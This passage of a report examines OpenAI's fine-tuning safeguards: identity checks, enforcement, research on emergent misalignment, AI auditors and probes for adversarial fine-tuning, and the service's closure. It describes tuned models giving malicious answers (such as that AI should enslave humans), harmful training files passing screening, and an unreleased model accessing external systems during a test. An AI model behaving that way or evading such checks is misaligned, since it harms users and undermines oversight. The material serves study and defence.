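OpenAI accepts only original, physical documents and sometimes asks for a selfie. It can decline an application without explanation, and its staff cannot override the result. Customers who fail keep their existing access. Those who pass may still be denied access to products that require a separate review.

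For some products, OpenAI now verifies the business as well as, or instead of, a person. It may check tax or company records, screen for risk and ask what the organisation does or how it intends to use OpenAI. These questions bring back a little of the product review that OpenAI dropped in 2022. In the April 2025 check, OpenAI verified who customers were without asking what they planned to do.

### Why OpenAI wanted to know who its customers were

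OpenAI wrote that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies, and that verification would reduce unsafe use while it continued to offer advanced models to everyone else. It did not mention fine-tuning, and it did not answer when IT Brew asked which threats had prompted the change (*OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*).

Several concerns may have led OpenAI to introduce identity checks. It had recently published research on people using its models for romance scams and to support surveillance. It was also worried about competitors collecting large numbers of its models' answers and training their own models on them. Bloomberg had reported in January 2025 that Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's *Business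 Terms* forbid customers to use its models' answers to develop competing models.

In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the research firm Forrester expected both concerns to have played a part. It added that OpenAI might want to enforce its rate limits better and to know who had sent a prompt that got past a model's safeguards.

The details of the identity check fit the aim of preventing copying particularly well. OpenAI let unverified customers use a model but withheld summaries of its reasoning. Those summaries would help train a competing model, but withholding them does little to stop scams.

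### What an identity check can do for fine-tuning

If a tuned model turns out to be dangerous, the identity check lets OpenAI connect the training file and later requests to a person whose document it has checked, and hold that person to account. The check also makes it harder for a banned customer to return, because a new email address is no longer enough to use the models that need verification. Under the stricter 2026 rule, that customer would need another person to pass the check.

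These benefits depend on OpenAI noticing the misuse first. Like other forms of gated access, verification does not show what a person intends or prevent accidental damage. Persona also does not examine the training data or the grader. Verified customers' files and tuned models therefore still go through OpenAI's other checks.

Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called verification a "baby step" in IT Brew's article and warned against "a false sense of security". Criminals can take over the account of someone who has passed verification, so she wanted providers' customers to look for abnormal behaviour in every exchange with a model. She also pointed out that OpenAI was verifying organisations and not each user, so a verified company with 500 employees might have submitted one person's document.

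Sean McHale of the consultancy West Monroe was more positive. He compared the check to the "know your customer" rules that cryptocurrency firms follow to prevent money laundering, and thought it was a simple form of regulation that needed no new system of records.

Both analysts can be right. Having to show a passport may be enough to deter someone experimenting casually with harmful training data. A well-funded group that wants to copy a model has more ways around the requirement, as developers argued in *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, and more reason to try them. OpenAI has not published how many banned customers the check has kept out.

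### Objections to handing over identity documents

Many developers objected to giving a company a scan of their face to use a programming tool. Replying to Sharma's announcement, one said that reinforcement fine-tuning sounded good but that the risk of providing a government ID was slightly too high. Others cancelled their payments or looked for another supplier.

Much of the criticism concerned Persona. A developer quoted its privacy policy, under which Persona destroys face-scan data when verification is complete or within three years of the person's last contact with the company. The quoted passage sets no period for keeping identity documents, and the developer assumed that Persona kept them forever. The developer also pointed out that Persona's software lets its clients retrieve the documents, so OpenAI might be able to see them.

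Another participant in the discussion, who was not a lawyer, argued that the check could break European data-protection law, which requires freely given consent for some uses of biometric data. The participant reasoned that consent is not free if OpenAI offers no equivalent alternative to the face scan. Nobody in the thread mentioned a ruling by a regulator.

In February 2026, researchers found almost 2,500 files of Persona's code on an open server. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the code supported 269 kinds of check, including facial recognition against watchlists and searches for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage. It also named OpenAI among the companies that used Persona to verify people's ages.

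Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said that the files contained code already on every user's device and that clients chose which checks they needed. In March the company added that the server held no personal data and that no client used all 269 checks, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). The incident revealed what Persona's software could do, but there is no evidence that it exposed anyone's documents. Fear of a leak is still reasonable, because in 2025 hackers went through a different contractor to obtain more than 70,000 government IDs from users of the chat platform Discord.

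Persona also said that its clients control how it handles and deletes data. If so, OpenAI decides how long Persona keeps a developer's documents. OpenAI's verification instructions do not give a retention period.

OpenAI argues that AI should be both widely available and safe, and that requiring identity verification for access to advanced models serves both aims. Anyone who refuses verification keeps the models they already have, but that access becomes less useful as the models age. One business had paid a year in advance for a chatbot service built on OpenAI's models, then found that without verification it could use only the GPT-4 generation.

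### Enforcement once a model is in use

OpenAI's usage policies apply to all use of its services, including fine-tuned models. Customers are responsible for what their own users do. Under the *Business Terms*, OpenAI could suspend a customer for repeated or material violations, after making reasonable efforts to give notice and a chance to fix the problem. A newer services agreement also requires customers to stop their users from breaking the rules.

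OpenAI can send a warning, suspend an account temporarily or close it permanently. Its stated reasons include harmful content, fraud and attempts to bypass safeguards. Customers can appeal, but OpenAI does not promise to restore the account.

Losing an account can disrupt a fine-tuning customer more than a customer that only sends prompts and can reuse them with another provider. The fine-tuning customer loses its tuned model, keeps only the training file, and would have to train and test a new model elsewhere.

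### The system for GPT-5 and later models

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI added a more specific procedure for finding people who seek hazardous information. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes these steps:

1. OpenAI classifies requests by risk.
2. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning by email.
3. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5.

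OpenAI recommends that businesses attach a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user, to each request, so that it does not have to cut off a whole organisation when one person among thousands breaks the rules. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises businesses to create the code by hashing the person's username or email address, which turns it into a string that does not show the original. OpenAI can then recognise the same person without learning their name, as long as the business sends the same code every time.

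If OpenAI suspects a user, it may first hold back the model's answer while it runs more checks. When it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user's safety identifier from its models. It cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a mistake could shut out an innocent user permanently. Businesses must prevent blocked people from opening another account with them. Safety identifiers are optional, but a business that does not use them risks losing access for all its users because of one of them.

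OpenAI first aimed these blocks at risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. Life sciences researchers who need a less restricted model for their work can apply to a special access programme.

By November 2026, OpenAI was using a similar system for its specialised cybersecurity models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. Suspicious activity above a threshold can lead to a seven-day loss of access. If end users have identifiers, OpenAI can limit the suspension to one of them after warnings and human review, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. OpenAI acknowledges that the system sometimes flags legitimate security work, and customers can ask to regain access before the seven days end.

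OpenAI documented this procedure for models that its customers could not fine-tune, since they could only fine-tune models older than GPT-5. Microsoft's approved customers could fine-tune GPT-5 on Azure, but Microsoft does the monitoring there.

In June 2026 OpenAI also wrote that it ran safety checks on "all fine-tuned models". The statement linked to its guide to supervised fine-tuning, so it most likely referred to the test after training rather than the seven-day procedure. For a tuned GPT-4.1 or o4-mini, OpenAI has published only the general rules on warnings and suspensions. It may classify requests to those models as well.

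### Suspensions over tuned models

OpenAI is not publicly known to have suspended a customer because of a fine-tuned model. Unreported cases may exist, since OpenAI notifies customers privately and a suspended business has little reason to publicise it.

The closest case is a forum thread, *API Policy Violation Warning*, by a developer whose app had thousands of users. OpenAI had warned the developer about users' requests and allowed about 14 days to fix the problem. The developer did not want to lose the fine-tuned models they had worked hard on. By the developer's account, OpenAI objected to what people had typed into the app, not to how the models behaved.

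The developer was already moderating some messages and planned to check more with OpenAI's Moderation API. This would block harmless messages and slow the app down, sometimes by more than a second per message. The developer had found that the same question could score up to ten times higher for harassment when it named Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden.

More than a week after the warning, the developer had made some changes but heard nothing further, and did not know whether the account was safe. No one in the thread reported a suspension. Identifying end users can be difficult even when a customer sends a code for each one. A customer who already did so wrote that the code in OpenAI's email matched none of them.

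## 2025 and 2026: tests of data screening and post-training evaluation

Knowing who a customer is helps a provider only if its other checks show that something is wrong. Egler, Schulman and Carlini report in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) that researchers continued to get harmful training past the checks on commercial fine-tuning services that year. Other work examined how training can damage a model beyond the subject it covers, and what better checks might detect.

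### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues reported that training a model to do one task badly could change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. They paired each of 6,000 requests for code with an answer that contained a security flaw, without marking the code as insecure. They then fine-tuned several models on these examples, including GPT-4o through OpenAI's service.

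The tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports such answers to 20% of a selected set of questions and 5.9% of a larger set. The original GPT-4o gave none on the selected questions, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the version of the paper published in *Nature*. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

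GPT-3.5 Turbo showed this behavior less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked for code. The team suspected that larger models were more vulnerable. That may be true for insecure code, but researchers at Imperial College London later got malicious answers 40% of the time from much smaller models trained on bad advice instead.

Any paying customer could have run the GPT-4o experiment, so OpenAI had good reason to investigate. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained GPT-4o on each set, asked the tuned models 44 open-ended questions and had another model grade the replies.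 Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

The OpenAI team found the same effect in o3-mini after reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A customer's badly designed grader might therefore do similar damage even if every prompt in the file is harmless.

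The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including villains. They propose that training on bad advice strengthens the characters more likely to give it, which then affects unrelated answers. They looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and was more active in every misaligned model. Increasing its activity in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, while decreasing it in misaligned models made them behave better.

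Later work broadly supports this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the pattern is present in models before any harmful training, which makes it a more convincing cause. The pattern is probably not the only cause, though, because OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also links the effect to a drop in other features.

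The effect also occurs in models other than GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of about 17% to 35% across several models and subjects after harmful training, while harmless training rarely caused misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have also produced the effect with harmless data, and the rate depends on the data, the model and the training settings. Two tuned models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways.

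In the original experiment, the insecure-code model still refused to give a recipe for napalm. A test that only checks refusals could miss a model that refuses dangerous requests but gives malicious answers to ordinary ones. OpenAI's refusals_v3 test may therefore be poorly suited to finding emergent misalignment, although its self-harm and hate categories would cover some of the malicious answers.

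Wang and colleagues also found that a model can change internally before tests of its answers detect misalignment. They mixed correct and wrong answers in files of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. The villain feature rose when only 5% were wrong, while the model's answers still showed 0% misalignment. Measuring the feature could therefore give an earlier warning, but a provider that blocked every model with a raised feature might block some that never misbehave.

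Training the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment back to about zero. This gives some support to Stanford HAI's earlier suggestion that providers repeat safety training after a customer's fine-tuning. However, Wang and colleagues warned that light retraining may not fix other kinds of misbehaviour. The secure code also made the model less likely to write insecure code, which its "customer" had trained it to do, so similar retraining could remove some of the skill an honest customer had paid for.

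### Why screening line by line is incomplete

Data screening checks training examples one at a time, but the harm may come from what a model learns from them together. A file can therefore pass screening and still produce a harmful model.

Providers do not have to screen each training example separately. The Moderation API classifies the text it receives regardless of what else is in the file, but OpenAI's own screen may consider the whole file, as its error message suggests. A provider could also have an AI model read many examples together and look for a pattern. That would be slower and more expensive, but it would remove the most obvious weakness of screening examples separately.

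Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence than it first appears that individually harmless examples can cause harm in combination, because each insecure program is bad by itself and a screen for security flaws could find it. Providers' screens mainly check for content such as violence and hate, so they miss insecure code partly because they have no category for it. Adding one could block legitimate training. A company might want to train a model on flawed code to teach programmers about it, and Egler and colleagues used such an educational dataset as one of their harmless cases because it does not lead to emergent misalignment.

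Better evidence comes from files in which each example really is harmless. The 2023 experiments had already shown that such files can weaken refusals, and the problem persists. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can look harmless to an automated monitor and still teach a small model misaligned behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found in small models that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and cause harm in another.

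Reading an entire training file is not enough to determine how dangerous it is, because its effect also depends on which model is trained on it. Fine-tuning on the insecure code changed GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions, but the same code did not have this effect on GPT-4o mini.

Harmful files can pass data screening. Egler and colleagues trained eight harmful models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the Moderation API flagged nothing in most of the training files. It flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, a public Nvidia dataset that the researchers used as a harmless case. One flagged passage was only a reflection on what death is. OpenAI's service apparently still accepted HelpSteer, another mismatch between the public tool and the company's own screen.

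Screening cannot catch every harmful job, but it does not have to, because a provider can also test the tuned model and monitor its use. Each check may catch what another misses, but they help less if they tend to miss the same jobs. If three independent checks each miss half of all harmful jobs, together they miss only an eighth, but if all three miss the same half, the second and third add nothing.

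### An AI auditor for each training job

Egler and colleagues tested a way to combine the checks. They gave an AI agent (a model that can use tools and choose its own next step) access to the training file, the base model and the tuned model. The agent could read examples, ask for a summary of the whole file, and put the same question to both models and compare the answers. It could also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, or adapt that test to what it had found in the file. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

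The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model. With each set of tools, it audited the eight harmful models and five harmless ones 20 times each, for a total of 260 audits per set. The harmless models had been trained on two general collections of good answers, the educational code, a dataset about proteins and disease, and text in Kashmiri.

The table gives the share of harmful audits the agent detected, depending on its tools and how many false positives the researchers allowed.

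| What the auditor could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the standard safety test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions and an adapted safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
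| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a 1% false positive rate, inspecting the training data alone caught 23.1% of the harmful jobs, and the standard test alone caught 19.4%. If the two worked independently, running both would catch about 38% (1 − 0.769 × 0.806), with roughly twice as many false positives. The agent caught 35.6% using both of these and questions to the models, and 47.7% when it could adapt the test to the training data. Much of the benefit therefore came from using one check to guide the next. OpenAI and Microsoft have described their file screen and model test as separate steps, and neither has said that the file influences the choice of test questions.

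The best result, a 56.2% detection rate, is less reliable than it looks, partly because the researchers chose the threshold on the same audits they used to measure the result. That rate allowed one false positive in 100 audits of harmless models, and it fell to 6.2% when they allowed none. Even if the 100 audits were independent, one false positive would be compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The audits were not independent, because they covered only five models.

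In the group audit, ten agents examined each job, and a lead agent read their reports and investigated further. Using only the training data and questions to the models, the group found 49.4% of the harmful jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

Some of the false positives were also debatable. Egler and colleagues labelled the model trained on Kashmiri harmless because nobody had meant any harm. But the model sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very usefully, so the agent had reason to flag it. A provider trying to catch attackers would consider this a mistake, but it might not be one if the goal is to make every tuned model safe. The agent had weaker grounds for flagging the protein data, which it treated as false medical information.

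### What false positives would cost

If a provider trained about 900 models a day, as OpenAI did on average up to April 2024, a 1% false-positive rate would stop about nine harmless jobs a day, or about 3,300 a year.

Most alarms would be false because most customers are honest. If one job in 1,000 were malicious, then out of 100,000 jobs the auditor would catch 56 of the 100 malicious ones and flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about one flagged job in 19 would be malicious, so a provider that automatically banned every flagged customer would mostly ban honest ones.

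Having employees review the flagged jobs looks affordable, since nine jobs a day at an hour each is little more than one person's work. Privacy may be the harder problem, because the employees would have to read customers' training data.

The audits would be cheap for large jobs but expensive for small ones. An audit with access to the data and both models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the researchers' own training jobs cost an average of $120. Audits with more tools cost more, and using a group of ten agents with a leader would presumably cost over $10. Even a $1 audit would have added over 40% to the price of OpenAI's $2.40 example job.

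A provider's response to an alarm matters as much as the detection rate. If the provider only rejects the job, an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 56.2% chance of detection and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 82%. If the provider closes the account after a confirmed detection and the attacker cannot open another, the chance of success stays at 44%. An identity check is therefore more useful with an imperfect auditor than alone.

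### Probes of the model in use

In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) tested a check that runs later, when a customer sends requests to a tuned model. The team, which included an Anthropic researcher, wanted to detect harmful requests that ordinary filters miss.

They used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while processing a prompt. The probe takes the activations h from one layer at the last token of the prompt, calculates a weighted sum, w·h + b, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. The provider chooses the score at which to act. The probe takes very little computing power because the model has to produce the activations anyway.

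The researchers fine-tuned separate versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for harmless and harmful purposes. Their benchmark contains seven harmful versions and six main harmless ones, with tasks such as answering general questions and predicting what a protein does. They trained the probe on some of the tuned models and held out others to test whether it would recognise kinds of attack it had not been trained on.

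The probe was over 99% accurate overall. Its lowest score on any kind of attack was 96.8%, on one the team had held out. OpenAI's Moderation API caught almost none of the harmful requests. A separate AI model that read the requests did very well on most kinds of attack but caught only 46% of the requests in one. The tuned model, when asked whether a request was safe, never scored below 87%, but an attacker who controls the training could teach it to give the wrong answer.

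The 99% figure is for individual requests, so it cannot be compared with the auditor's 56%, which is for whole training jobs. It also depends on training the probe on some examples of the kind of attack it has to detect. A probe trained only on openly harmful requests did poorly, and one also trained on a single kind of hidden attack did much better. The researchers did not test attackers who knew about the probe and trained their models to defeat it.

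Youstra and colleagues describe the false-positive rate as low to moderate. A false alarm from a probe does less harm than one from an auditor, because it can delay a single answer instead of a whole model, but a probe has many more chances to raise one. If a popular tuned model receives 100,000 harmless requests a day and the probe wrongly flags 0.5% of them, that makes 500 false alarms a day. The provider could send flagged requests to a slower second check and act against an account only after repeated alarms. This would work less well for a customer such as a security company, whose ordinary requests may all resemble harmful ones.

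A probe for harmful requests would also do little about emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to innocent requests. To address this, a provider needs a filter on the answers or a better test before deployment.

### Who could run these defences

The auditor needs the training file and a way to query the model before and after training, but not the weights. A provider has both for every fine-tuning job. Outside researchers can audit only models they trained themselves, as Egler and colleagues did. Customers worried about accidental damage can also audit their own models, though sending hundreds of harmful test requests might look like misuse to the provider.

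Probes need the model's activations, which customers of closed models cannot see. OpenAI's early-warning method also needs a sparse autoencoder, which Wang and colleagues trained on part of GPT-4o's original training data. They then compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. On a cloud platform, the necessary data and tools may be split between companies. Microsoft has the customer's fine-tuning file and runs the OpenAI model, but OpenAI has the original training data and the research tools. The two companies could share a finished probe or autoencoder without sharing any customer's data.

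None of these three studies reports that a provider has deployed its defence. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls its methods preliminary and says they "could be developed into" an early-warning system. Egler and colleagues write that their auditor needs more work before production use because attackers could still often evade it. Youstra and colleagues consider their probe ready for real-world use without further adjustment. That seems premature, since they tested it on one open-weight model against attackers who did not try to defeat it.

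The checks that OpenAI and Microsoft have described for their customers do not include any of these methods. Egler and colleagues have published their code, so a provider could start by running the auditor alongside its existing checks without blocking anyone. At 900 jobs a day, this would produce 27,000 audits of customers' models in a month, enough for a far better estimate of the false-positive rate than 100 audits of five models.

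## August 2025 to December 2026: OpenAI withholds its newest models and closes self-serve fine-tuning

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano to developers, but did not offer self-serve fine-tuning for any of them. Nine months later it began to close the fine-tuning service altogether.

OpenAI had opened earlier flagship models to fine-tuning quickly. GPT-4o became available for tuning about three months after its release. Customers could tune GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on the day of their release, 14 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. After GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and GPT-6 but offered self-serve fine-tuning for none of them. It added its last new fine-tuning feature, direct preference optimization for the GPT-4.1 models, on 4 June 2025, 11 months before it announced the end of the service.

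At first OpenAI seemed to be planning to open GPT-5 fine-tuning more widely. In October 2025 it was testing reinforcement fine-tuning of the model in a private beta with dozens of customers "before wider release", according to OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025). The testers could train GPT-5 to call the right tools at the right time and set their own grading criteria. The wider release came only on Azure, for customers Microsoft approves.

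Customers outside the beta learned little. In the forum thread *Is GPT-5 fine-tuning available?*, a developer deciding whether to wait for GPT-5 asked when tuning would be available and whether there was a technical reason new models might not support it at release. The thread closed automatically after 24 hours without an answer from OpenAI.

### The closing timetable

OpenAI notified developers of the closure on 7 May 2026. A tuned model stops working when OpenAI shuts down its base model, so the table lists both the steps of the closure and the relevant shutdown dates. The dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and from the November update, which added the January 2027 shutdowns.

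| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | New training jobs for organisations that have never fine-tuned |
| 2 July 2026 | New jobs for organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 23 October 2026 | o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, with their tuned versions; tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 |
| 11 December 2026 | GPT-5, with any tuned versions |
| 6 January 2027 | All new self-serve jobs |
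| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with their tuned versions |

Newcomers got no notice, because the first step took effect on the day of the announcement. Existing customers got eight months' notice if they kept using their tuned models. The 2 July cutoff depended on use in the previous sixty days, back to 3 May, so a customer who read the notice on 7 May could probably keep the right to train by sending a single request to an old tuned model. A company that had stopped using its tuned model in the spring and missed the notice lost that right.

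OpenAI announced on 14 October that it would shut down the four remaining tunable models on 14 January, so a model trained on the final training date, 6 January, will run for only eight days. In some cases OpenAI sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date, but customers must negotiate this with its sales team.

Three months' notice also appears to be half of what OpenAI promises for generally available models. One participant in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, had expected six months for the GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI's policy allows a faster shutdown for safety or compliance reasons, but the company has cited neither. It also gave about three months' notice for its text-to-speech models, so the short notice may be unrelated to fine-tuning.

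OpenAI added to the confusion by promising to keep tuned models running until it "deprecated" their base models. Digital Matters pointed out that OpenAI defines deprecation as the announcement of a shutdown. By that definition, tuned versions of o4-mini should have stopped working on 22 April, two weeks before OpenAI made the promise. In practice, OpenAI kept them running until the shutdown. By November it had added a plain statement that tuned models follow the same schedule as their base models.

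Outside the private GPT-5 beta, reinforcement fine-tuning at OpenAI ended before the final date for training. The only other model open to it was o4-mini, which OpenAI shut down on 23 October, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). OpenAI recommended replacing tuned versions of o4-mini with GPT-5.6 Terra, which customers could use but not tune. The private beta may have continued for some time, but GPT-5 leaves OpenAI's service on 11 December, after 16 months on sale without ever being open to self-serve tuning.

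OpenAI's notices cover only self-serve training. OpenAI has not announced an end to Custom Models or assisted fine-tuning, the programmes in which its staff adapted models for companies such as Harvey and SK Telecom. It also has not said whether these programmes still accept customers.

OpenAI now specialises models itself for some fields. It sells GPT-6 Rosalind for life sciences research and GPT-6 Cyber for security testing, and it decides which organisations may use them. A pharmaceutical company can apply to use GPT-6 Rosalind, but it cannot train GPT-6 on data from its own experiments through the self-serve service.

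### The gap between flagship and tunable models

Each cell below lists a developer's flagship model and, after the slash, the most capable model it is known to have opened to self-serve fine-tuning.

| Date | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | GPT-4 / GPT-3.5 Turbo | PaLM 2 / PaLM 2 | Claude 2 / none |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o / GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro / Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Claude 3 Haiku, in preview |
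| May 2025 | o3 / GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro / Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude Opus 4 / Claude 3 Haiku |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 / GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro / Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.1 / Claude 3 Haiku |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra / GPT-4.1 for active existing customers, none for new ones | Gemini 4 Carbon / Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Fable 5.2 / Claude 3 Haiku at most |

Google may have opened Gemini 2.5 Pro by August 2025, since customers could tune it by that December.

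The gap disappeared at OpenAI in August 2024. In May 2025 it was only two days, the time between the releases of GPT-4.1 and o3, but only o3 was a reasoning model. Customers who passed the identity check could tune o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model released on the same day as o3. The gap grew to almost four months with GPT-5 and to 19 months with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026.

Google's customers can tune a model about two months older than the flagship, though it comes from the cheaper Flash line. Claude 3 Haiku is 32 months older than Claude Fable 5.2. The three developers have similar knowledge of the attacks on fine-tuning but very different policies, so the attacks alone cannot explain the differences.

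### OpenAI's stated reason

In its email to developers, OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting was "cheaper and faster", and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quoted the email and noted that the company had recommended fine-tuning to businesses as the "tailored option" only a year earlier.

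Published prices support the claim about cost, at least for the larger models. When OpenAI launched tuning for GPT-4o in 2024, using a tuned version cost $3.75 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna, the replacement it now recommends, costs $0.10 and $0.50. If a tuned GPT-4o needs a 200-token prompt to produce a 50-token answer, a thousand requests cost $1.50. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Luna could produce answers of the same length from 5,000-token prompts full of instructions and examples for about $0.53 per thousand requests. It would cost more than the tuned GPT-4o only if its prompts were longer than 14,750 tokens.

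However, GPT-6 Luna came out in September, four months after the email. In May, a participant in the forum discussion complained of "huge hikes" in the prices of OpenAI's new models that year. But GPT-5 nano already cost only $0.05 per million input tokens, so whether customers could save money by prompting in May depended on which model could do the job. The saving would also have been smaller for customers who had tuned GPT-4.1 nano, which was one of OpenAI's cheapest models.

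Two customers said prompting was not an adequate substitute for fine-tuning in their work. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who uses a tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters wrote that prompts and document search were not enough for a consistent personality. Another customer, who had tuned a model for a particular profession, found general models never accurate enough. Neither reported testing the newest models.

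Google released supervised tuning for four Gemini 3 models in October and November 2026, months after OpenAI's email. This is evidence against the idea that better models have made fine-tuning obsolete. OpenAI may have been right about its own customers, but Google evidently still expected enough demand for tuning to add models.

### Demand, cost and safety

OpenAI's own explanation is close to low demand. Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that makes tools for monitoring AI systems, called the closure a strong sign that the average AI engineer does not want to fine-tune. Sawers reports that, in Voss's view, a few companies, such as Cursor, train models constantly with their own specialists and computing clusters, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Rinat Abdullin, founder of the consultancy BitGN, argued that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and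 money and is too risky for both vendors and users.

OpenAI has published no recent customer numbers to check this against. The last known figure is from April 2024, before OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning. On Azure, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still had enough users in February 2026 for Microsoft to extend support, as davevoutila announced.

OpenAI would also be partly responsible for any fall in demand for its fine-tuning. By May 2026 its newest tunable model was almost 13 months old. A company might well prefer an untuned GPT-5.5 to a tuned GPT-4.1 and still want to tune GPT-5.5.

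The evidence that cost was the reason is circumstantial. A customer in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money, and another developer guessed that it was short of computing power. Neither had inside knowledge, but OpenAI was cutting other products at the time. In March 2026 it announced the end of its video app Sora, barely six months after launch. Malay Mail's *End of side quest* (2026) reported that OpenAI's costs were rising far faster than its revenue, and that its applications chief, Fidji Simo, had told staff not to let "side quests" distract them. In June OpenAI announced the end of its platform for testing models and of Agent Builder, a tool for designing automated workflows that it had launched the previous October.

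Fine-tuning fits this pattern. The training service needs engineers and computing power, and each tunable base model must stay online for as long as customers depend on tuned versions of it. Closing the service allowed OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and move everyone to newer models. This explanation is compatible with the one in the email, since a product with shrinking demand is an obvious one to cut.

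Safety is the explanation with the least direct evidence. OpenAI did not mention it in its closing notice or in the reasons Sawers quotes from its email. OpenAI also let active customers keep training for eight months. A company worried about an urgent danger would be unlikely to allow that, because a malicious customer would have had a tuned model and could have met the 60-day condition.

Safety is a more plausible reason why OpenAI never opened GPT-5 to self-serve tuning. OpenAI released the model with a new procedure for cutting off organisations that repeatedly sought hazardous information, which suggests that it considered GPT-5 more dangerous than its predecessors. Letting customers train away the model's refusals would have made the procedure harder to enforce. But the private beta also had the ordinary purpose of refining the method, and OpenAI has never said which concern was decisive.

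### What the safety frameworks cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a framework for dealing with the most severe risks from their models, but none has cited its framework as the reason for a decision on customers' fine-tuning.

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* mentioned fine-tuning as something that might draw out a model's abilities better than ordinary use. This matters for measuring how dangerous a model could become, which is a separate question from who may train it. The April 2025 version concentrates on the safeguards that future, more capable models will need.

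Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025). He probably meant OpenAI's own experiments on what a model can do after further training, because OpenAI was already testing customers' tuned models before releasing them.

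Three weeks after announcing that it would close fine-tuning, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company was preparing a new version of the framework, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. That revision came three months after the fine-tuning announcement, so it does not help explain the closure.

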